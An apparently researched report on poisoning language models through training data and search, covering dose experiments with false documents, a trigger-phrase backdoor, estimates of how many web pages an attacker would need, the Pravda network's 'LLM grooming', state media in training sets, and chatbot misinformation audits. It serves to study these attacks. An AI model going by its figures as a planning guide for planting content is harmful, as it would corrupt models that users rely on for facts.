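If overwriting a fact depends on the absolute number of false documents, a fixed number, such as 250, is enough however many true documents there are. If it depends on their share, the number of false documents has to grow with the number of true ones, and reaching a share of one half takes as many false documents as true ones. For a fact that appears in 100,000 true documents, the first rule requires 250 false documents and the second requires 100,000, which is 400 times as many.

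In most experiments that set false text against true text, the result seems to depend more on the share of text that is false than on the number of false documents. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. In one condition, all the wrong solutions followed the same false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models had no preference for the truth. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% were false, in 90%.

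Random errors displaced the correct answer less than a consistent falsehood did. When the training text had one random error for every correct solution, the largest of the main models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided among the correct solution and all the possible errors. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would have given it 50%. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one got 36%, compared with 20% from copying frequencies. This resistance to random errors offers little protection against planted content, which usually repeats one version of a claim.

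*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) reports a similar test on facts that models had already learned, such as which animal runs fastest. The researchers continued training four Qwen models on texts about 52 facts and varied the proportion of texts that were false.

| False share of the texts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

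Another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. If 30% did so throughout, the false version made up roughly 10%, 43% and 85% of the remaining answers, so the models came close to reproducing the proportions in the new text, and their earlier training protected them only slightly.

This experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the share of false texts from the effect of their number, because the total amount of text was fixed and both rose together. If the texts were divided equally among the facts, each fact had about 920, so a 10% share meant about 90 false texts and a 50% share about 460. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after roughly 1,000 training steps, or nearly 80 false texts per fact.

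Answers about concrete and frequently mentioned facts shifted more than answers about specialized or dated ones, which goes against the idea that being well known protects a fact. This may be because Churina and colleagues chose a believable false answer for every question, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah", so even well-known facts had a plausible alternative. With only 52 facts, the pattern could also come from other differences between them.

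Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work by Kang and Choi (2023) as evidence that when claims in the training data conflict, models favor the one that appears more often. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models also learn more readily from formal text and text with fewer spelling errors. The paper attributes this to a tendency to trust features associated with text that agrees with most of the data. For an established fact, most of the data is accurate, so documents that resemble the accurate ones would have an advantage.

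The findings about count and share are consistent if share is measured within the text about the question, not the whole training set. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, practically every document with the trigger phrase was planted, so the planted share was close to 100% no matter how much unrelated text was in the training set. The attack then needed only enough documents for the model to learn the pattern. A data void works the same way. For an established fact, the planted documents would need to reach that minimum and also make up a large enough share of the documents on the same point. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, none of which varied the numbers of true and false documents independently for a real fact.

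#### Planting beliefs during pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) more closely matches how a planted page would reach a commercial model. During pretraining, the researchers planted text that favored one side of a factual or product comparison, with no trigger. The models still leaned toward that side after further training turned them into chatbots.

According to Souly and colleagues, planted text made up 0.1% of the training data in that work. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, that share would be 10 billion tokens, or 20 million documents of the length Slocum and colleagues used. A campaign might need far fewer documents if all that matters is planted text's share of the text on one question, but the result doesn't show how many.

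In a *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues (2025) studied medical misinformation in training data. According to Tian and Rizoiu, the team had clinicians rate the harm in passages from the models without knowing which model had written them. These ratings measure how dangerous a model's medical writing has become, but not how many documents it takes to reverse a particular answer.

### From finetuning to a full training run

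Changing a model's answer about an established fact through the open web would probably take more false text than the finetuning experiments used. In Slocum's experiment, half of the new training text supported a single false claim. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with 1,000 sentences per country, false sentences made up about 35% of the text. Both experiments added this text after the rest of the model's training was finished. Planted pages in a normal training set would be spread out, and the model would keep training on accurate pages about the same subject.

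The timing may explain why 40,000 false documents could make a model use the wrong law of gravity. Its original training text must have contained far more correct statements about gravity, but the false documents were a large majority of its most recent training text.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, also matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares three learning rates for training on documents that each came with a label stating a fact. At the lowest rate, the model accepted a false fact only when the label was present, but at the two higher rates it also accepted the fact without the label. A document count therefore means little without the learning rate, which companies rarely publish.

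Later training can weaken a planted belief or leave it unchanged. Clean text gradually weakened Souly's language-switching trigger, but text on other subjects did not remove Tian and Rizoiu's wrong capitals. The planted preferences in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also persisted through chatbot training. For an established fact, the later text would usually include accurate statements, and such statements restored the right capital on direct tests.

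Most of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't appear to protect a model. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting beliefs worked better in larger models, and the largest of the four models in Churina's experiment gave false answers at the highest rate.

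## How much planted text reaches the training data?

Probably only a small fraction of planted text reaches the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that each attempt to plant a comment on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting the text into a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would mean trying about 190,000 pages. Governments that control news media get far more text into training data, even without aiming at AI systems. More than 3 million documents in one open Chinese-language training set share long passages with news that the Chinese state scripted or selected.

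### From a web page to a training set

Most AI companies say little about how they choose training text, but the Allen Institute for AI describes each step for its open model Olmo 3 in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion | |
| Filtering | 38.8 billion | 85% |
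| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% |
| Choosing the final mix | 3.15 billion | 67% |

About one crawled document in 80 reached the training data. A distinct page was more likely to be included, because many of the 252.6 billion documents came from repeat visits to the same page.

**Crawling.** Common Crawl covers only part of the web and, according to the Mozilla Foundation, gives priority to domains that other sites often link to. Site owners can also ask AI crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a crawler-instruction file asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. The news that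 crawlers can still collect may therefore be getting less reliable. This probably matters less for textbook facts, which also appear in encyclopedias, on government sites and in older crawls.

**Filtering.** Olmo 3's filters removed spam, repetitive pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages not in English. They did not check whether the text was true.

**Removing duplicates** affects mass-produced copies most. If a campaign publishes the same article on 1,000 websites, a pipeline like Olmo 3's keeps one copy, even if the sites add different headers and footers. Rewording the article gets around checks that compare text, but some developers now also compare meaning, as *CuraWeb* (2026) describes.

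Some developers remove fewer duplicates. FineWeb, another large collection drawn from Common Crawl, removes them only within each release of its English data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. Some developers put copies back because they think people copy good pages more often. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports better models after repeating documents according to how many copies existed. The training data for the Swiss model Apertus included up to eight copies of some high-quality documents, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025). But very large groups of copies usually look like spam, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) limits their weight.

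**Mixing.** Olmo 3's developers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They favored topics such as science and software, dropped low-scoring pages, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A planted page with a high quality score could therefore appear in the training data more than once.

### The inclusion rate for comments

Graf and colleagues multiplied three probabilities to estimate how often a planted comment would reach a training set:

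P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in stored pages with test comments, without posting anything on real websites, and processed the pages with the tools used for Olmo 3. The test comment was still present in 71.9% of cases after software extracted the main text. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general filters, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters.

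Removing duplicates filters out more copied articles than any other step, but it had no effect on the comments, presumably because the software compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

How much planted text reaches the training data depends heavily on where it is placed. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no automated text ads, because those ads load only when a browser runs the page's code.

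The 0.13% is an estimate for one pipeline, and companies may crawl and filter differently. It also includes every page with comments, whether or not an outsider could post there. In another sample from the same crawl, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. Counting only such pages would lower the rate to about 0.03%, and defenses against automated posting could lower it further.

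### How many pages would it take?

The number of pages someone would have to try is the number of documents wanted divided by the inclusion rate:

**pages needed = documents wanted / inclusion rate**

| Documents wanted | Pages needed at 0.13% |
|---|---|
| 250 | about 190,000 |
| 2,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | about 7.7 million |

A dose of 250 documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while finetuned models typically began to accept a false claim at doses of 2,000 to 10,000. An attempt to post comments on 190,000 pages would produce only about 6,500 comments, because most of the pages would have no comment section. At the lower rate of 0.03%, getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on more than 800,000 pages.

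The figures in the millions are only an illustration, because they combine a dose from one kind of experiment with a rate from another. The dose comes from finetuning on concentrated false text, and a full training run could require a much higher one. The rate applies to comments, which averaged about 38 words, or 50 tokens, while the finetuning documents were ten times as long and entirely about the false claim. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the range becomes 15 to 77 million pages. But whole articles on a well-linked site might reach the training data far more often than comments do.

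Some companies also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish survived in only 1.2%. If a company rewrote everything, the gibberish attack would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000, while the range of pages needed for false claims would rise only by about half.

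Planted text that reaches the training data may have little effect on the finished chatbot. Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch with short passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.001% of the training text, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. For a model of that size, 0.001% was about half a million tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments' worth of text. After chatbot training, the difference fell from 11 percentage points to 2. These comparisons have no established correct answer, so a well-known fact would probably be harder to shift.

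### Kremlin-linked pages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Each monthly release has about 2 billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it. If Olmo 3's pipeline kept these pages at its average rate, about 500 would remain. That is more than 250, but they would be spread over many stories.

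DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, also looked for signs that a model had been trained on such pages. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab infers from this that archived pages don't always reach the training data. But models memorize only some of their training data, so the pages could still have been in it. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because the network published most of its pages after the model's training cutoff.

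Larger counts may overstate the amount of planted text. In the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-related domains in the 2024 crawls. But the count starts in 2013, years before the network's English site existed, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which well-known newspapers have Pravda in their names. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

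Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under European Union sanctions. But blocking a domain doesn't remove copies of its text on other sites, and research on Chinese state media suggests that such copying is common.

### State media in training data

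*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official app. It found that 3.1 million of the 189 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with those articles. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains.

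The share was much higher for documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24%. For soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate of 1.64%. If the effect of planted text depends on its share of the writing about one question, state media influence political answers much more than one would expect from the overall rate.

Commercial models have apparently learned some of this text. The tested GPT and Claude models completed 3% to almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media when given the first half, a rate at least as high as for ordinary Chinese web text.

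To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on random Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and less strongly to Korean, whose writing shares some characters with Chinese.

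Commercial models show a similar difference between languages. Raters compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about China and chose the one originally written in Chinese as more favorable 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions about other subjects. In a rerun by Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, newer models tended to be even more favorable to China in Chinese. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language also favored the government more where the press was less free. These comparisons can't prove that training data caused the difference. They also measure how favorable an answer is, which can change without any false statement about an established fact.

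The amount of state media varies widely by language. Li and colleagues counted pages from the websites of state-funded or state-run outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
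| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | not given |
| Chinese | 0.2% | not given |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% |

Li and colleagues' 0.2% for Chinese covers only the outlets' own websites, while Waight's 1.64% also includes matches on other sites. Government or news domains supplied 12% of Waight's matches, or about 0.2% of all documents in that collection. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the collections and lists of outlets differ.

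The English figure of 93% is up from 39% in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The outlets labeled "controlled" include American government broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, so they don't all support the same side.

State media shows that a large, steady publisher can supply much of the text on a subject, especially in a language with few other sources. There may be thousands of reliable pages about a fact in English but very few in Uyghur. Most state media isn't planted content in the strict sense, though, because governments publish it for human readers.

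### How the training route compares with search

In the publishing experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI-search platforms that cited the invented concept began doing so between 24 hours and more than five days after publication. Text takes much longer to reach a chatbot through training. Olmo 3's web data ended in December 2024, and its developers described the model about a year later. The delay can be shorter for commercial models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 three months after the model's training data ended.

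Writing the text costs little whether it is meant to reach a chatbot through search or through training, but training requires far more successful placements. One page can fill a gap through search, while even the 250-document attack would require trying about 190,000 pages at the estimated success rate for comments. However, the same pages could end up in several models' training data because many developers use Common Crawl.

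**Persistence.** Search companies can block a planted page as soon as they find it. DFRLab says the only fix for a model shaped by harmful text is to retrain it from scratch. This is probably too strong. Further training on true sentences restored the right capitals on Tian and Rizoiu's direct test, though it didn't always repair the models' other answers. Deleting a planted page doesn't remove it from older Common Crawl releases, so developers may still train models on it years later.

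## Have propaganda networks changed answers about well-covered events?

There is no good evidence that they have. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked leading chatbots about the 2022 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all but one correctly called it a Russian atrocity and rejected the Kremlin's denials. The exception, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, repeated China's official position (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*). Propaganda is much more successful with claims that reliable sources have hardly covered. But no audit has compared the same claim with and without a campaign behind it, so it is hard to tell how much of that success comes from publishing millions of articles.

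### The Pravda network

Most of the evidence concerns the Kremlin-linked Pravda network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted about 150 sites, aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, says a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network. The sites do no reporting of their own and instead copy posts from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels, often with automatic translation.

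NewsGuard puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. This figure is a rough projection from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the nonprofit American Sunlight Project. The group counted the articles on ten sites over 48 hours in early 2025, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sampled articles. The sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined, so the true total may be considerably higher. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, gives a lower estimate of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million a year, rising to as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025.

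These totals are a poor guide to how much planted content repeats any one claim. NewsGuard identified 207 false claims on the network, but many of the articles are ordinary news or translations of one another. Of 100 articles that the American site published on January 30, 2025, 20 were about a plane crash in Washington.

### The grooming hypothesis

The American Sunlight Project suggested that the network publishes mainly for software rather than people, and called this practice LLM grooming. Its evidence is indirect. The sites have no search function, scroll badly, and get few visitors. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The nonprofit also considered that the network might be saturating the web so that people and publications pick up the material, or repeating claims in several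 places to make them more believable. It did not test any chatbots.

DFRLab is more confident and considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. This is a judgment about the network's intent, and its method could still fail.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, analysts asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and posed as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes adding instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

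In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, that it used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules partly support the last complaint, because they counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution. NewsGuard also did not report separate rates for the three kinds of prompt. It sells AI companies data on false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

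The audit doesn't show that the false answers came from the Pravda network. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of its false stories, and some of those answers debunked the claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them (63%) had no such link. A missing link doesn't rule the network out, because two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources and any chatbot can use a page without citing it. But the network had copied the claims from elsewhere, so the chatbots could have found them there instead.

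The August 2025 audit tested false claims in the news generally, not only those from Pravda sites. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to the arrival of web search. If the remaining answers were all debunks, the debunk rate also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling.

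NewsGuard's results also vary from month to month. The rate was 20% in July 2025 (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and more than 28% in January 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). That same January, NewsGuard retested five Pravda claims, and chatbots repeated them in half of cases, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*.

| Audit | Claims tested | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer |
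|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claims in the news | 18% | 31% |
| March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 33% | 18% |
| July 2025 | Claims in the news | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | Claims in the news | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 10 claims in the news | More than 28% | Not given |
| January 2026 | 5 claims from the Pravda network | About 50% | Not given |

In 2025, the rate for Pravda claims was within the range for other false claims in the news, so there was no sign that millions of articles had helped them. The January 2026 results suggest that the articles did help, but they cover only five claims, and two unusually successful ones could explain the gap.

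The choice of chatbot made a larger difference. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, ChatGPT 40% and Inflection's Pi 57%, according to The Decoder, although the same propaganda was on the web for all of them. But Claude was one of six chatbots that repeated a Pravda story in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament supposedly compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. In a 2026 benchmark, the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives and also found wide differences. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

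### Thirteen questions, asked 416 times

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They put each of 13 English questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. This produced the 416 answers mentioned earlier. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Three of the questions concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five closely matched details in Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists the citations for each question, which add up as follows.

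| Kind of claim | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow details from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Of all the questions in these audits, those about biological weapons come closest to a matched comparison of a covered and an uncovered claim. No chatbot cited a Pravda site when the researchers asked whether American laboratories were developing such weapons in Ukraine. When they asked the same about Armenia, Copilot cited one in all eight of its answers. Even a narrow version of the Ukrainian story, about two dozen CIA laboratories near the Russian border, produced no citations of Pravda sites. The accusation is nearly the same in both countries, but reliable media have written much more about the Ukrainian version. The comparison covers only one accusation,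 however, and only Copilot's answers differed.

#### How much can 13 questions show?

The evidence is weaker than the number of answers makes it look, because most of the answers are repeats. All 34 citations came from five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of those citations. If the five questions had been picked at random from the 13, there would have been about a 20% chance that they included none of the three broad ones. Half of the ten narrower questions also produced no citations, so being narrow wasn't enough for a question to produce one.

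Data voids also explain the citations better than the false answers. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have retrieved one without citing it, learned the claims in training, or made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same claims and none made up a web address. But they didn't test other explanations, and they say they can't rule invention out.

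They also argue that successful grooming would have led to Pravda citations on all kinds of questions, not only narrow ones. That is a reasonable test of whether the network had flooded search results, but a poor test of whether training on Pravda articles had changed a model's answers. A citation shows what the chatbot found in a search, not what the model had learned. Such training could have produced false answers without any citation, like Gemini's.

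### Are the gaps deliberate?

Propagandists can create a data void as well as fill one. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied having such an instructor. Before then, the only Jepp Hansen online was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so a search for the name turned up little besides the false story. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence.

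Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps in this way, but doubt that the Pravda network does. They would expect such a campaign to concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that copies this indiscriminately will fill many gaps without aiming at them, especially if its sources invent people and events.

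The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi writes that chatbots tend to be reliable on well-documented events and go wrong where credible coverage is limited or scattered across languages. NewsGuard's June 2025 report similarly blames that month's failures on reliable reporting that was scarce or arrived later than the false claims. They still disagree about the cause, with NewsGuard emphasizing the volume of repeated falsehoods and Alyukov and colleagues emphasizing the shortage of accurate pages.

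### How 33% and 5% can both be right

The wording of a question might affect a chatbot's answer, since a question that assumes an event happened invites an explanation of it. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited a Pravda site. These results don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the first counts repetitions of the claim and the second counts citations.

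Wording could even account for the whole difference. If NewsGuard's neutral questions had produced false answers only 5% of the time, the other two kinds of prompt would have needed a rate of about 48% to bring the average to 33%. The result for Truth Social makes that plausible, but we can't check it without separate rates for each kind of prompt.

Differences in scoring also account for some of the gap. Twenty of the answers in Alyukov's study cited a Pravda site but called the claim unverified or presented it as one of several conflicting reports. The team did not count these as support for disinformation, but NewsGuard might have counted some of them as false. Adding all 20 would raise the 5% figure to about 10%.

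The claims and chatbots also differed, and Alyukov ran his test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, so companies had time to respond. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025, but Copilot still cited Pravda sites in 28 of its answers in Alyukov's April test, so any fix was incomplete.

NewsGuard's audit tested chatbots on known falsehoods with difficult prompts, including some from a user who wants a false answer, while Alyukov's audit used direct questions about a small set of claims, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users receive Russian disinformation.

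### Thirty recent falsehoods

Chatbots did better in a more recent test. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard published an experiment with 30 questions, each based on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The team put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

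One question was about a heavily covered event. In June 2026 Russia shelled the thousand-year-old Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. This question is a harder test than a neutral one, and the shelling is a better example of a well-covered event than most of the claims in the 2025 audits. But NPR's article doesn't compare results for heavily and lightly covered stories, so this is only one favorable case.

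AI summaries in search results did worse than the chatbots. Together, they debunked the false stories more often than not, but the products varied widely:

- Google's AI Overview appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the stories.
- Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the story.
- DuckDuckGo's summaries fell between the two on both counts.

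To compare AI answers with ordinary search, NPR counted complete failures. An AI answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if all its relevant links gave only false information. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The measure favors search engines, because a page passed if it had one accurate link, even if a reader might never open it. This strengthens the evidence that chatbots did better than search engines, but weakens the evidence that AI summaries did worse.

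The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages rather than from finding fewer bad ones. For example, when the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

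Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. It also said it had updated some of the responses. Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. These fixes make later tests of the same questions hard to interpret.

### Later audits of obscure claims

Chatbots did worse when researchers chose claims with little mainstream coverage. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted but mainstream media had not covered. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

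Far fewer answers endorsed the claim than repeated it. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question, ranging from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence, so a single test of a claim like this would have been close to meaningless.

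In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published an audit of how AI models respond to 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization set up by the founder of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers from five companies' models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never the public version of ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product.

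### What did millions of articles buy?

The Pravda network's many articles have led chatbots to cite it sometimes, mostly on subjects with little other coverage, but have had no visible effect on answers about widely debunked claims. Its German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. All of the claims in the Demos audit appeared in just ten articles. This suggests that a campaign doesn't need enormous volume to influence answers about obscure claims, although other sites may have repeated the claims Demos tested, and the two tests used different questions.

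One of the debunked claims appears to be an exception. NewsGuard describes a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump as widely debunked, yet four of ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. When Alyukov's team asked Grok about it, six of its eight answers cited a Pravda site. However, fact-checkers are nearly the only reliable sources likely to write about an event that never happened, and a few fact-checks give much less protection than the reporting on a real massacre or a shelled monastery.

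Some of the network's influence may be indirect. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X cited Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot that screens out Pravda sites could still pick up their claims from a more reputable page that cites them. Some of the network's pages have also reached Common Crawl, though their effect on models is unknown.

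To measure the effect of the volume of planted content, researchers would need to know how chatbots would have answered without it. Removing the Pravda sites from search results wouldn't be enough, because the claims also appear in the sources those sites copied. In a May 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other unreliable sources instead. Sadeghi takes this as evidence that saturation matters more than any single source. The finding is equally consistent with a data void, where one remaining page can supply the answer.

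GDI came closest to the missing comparison when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions (10 answers in one and 13 in the other), but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The list removed known propaganda sites but not any copies of their claims elsewhere on the web, so the test could not show how Claude would have answered if the campaign had never happened.

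## Can a question be worded so that an established fact has no coverage?

Yes, because the web can cover a subject well without answering a particular question about it. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews included advice to eat at least one small rock a day. It is well known that rocks aren't food, but almost no pages discussed how many to eat, and one of the few that did was a joke. Unusual wording doesn't always have this effect, since chatbots reject many questions built on famous falsehoods, and an odd question affects only the people who ask it.

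### How many rocks should I eat?

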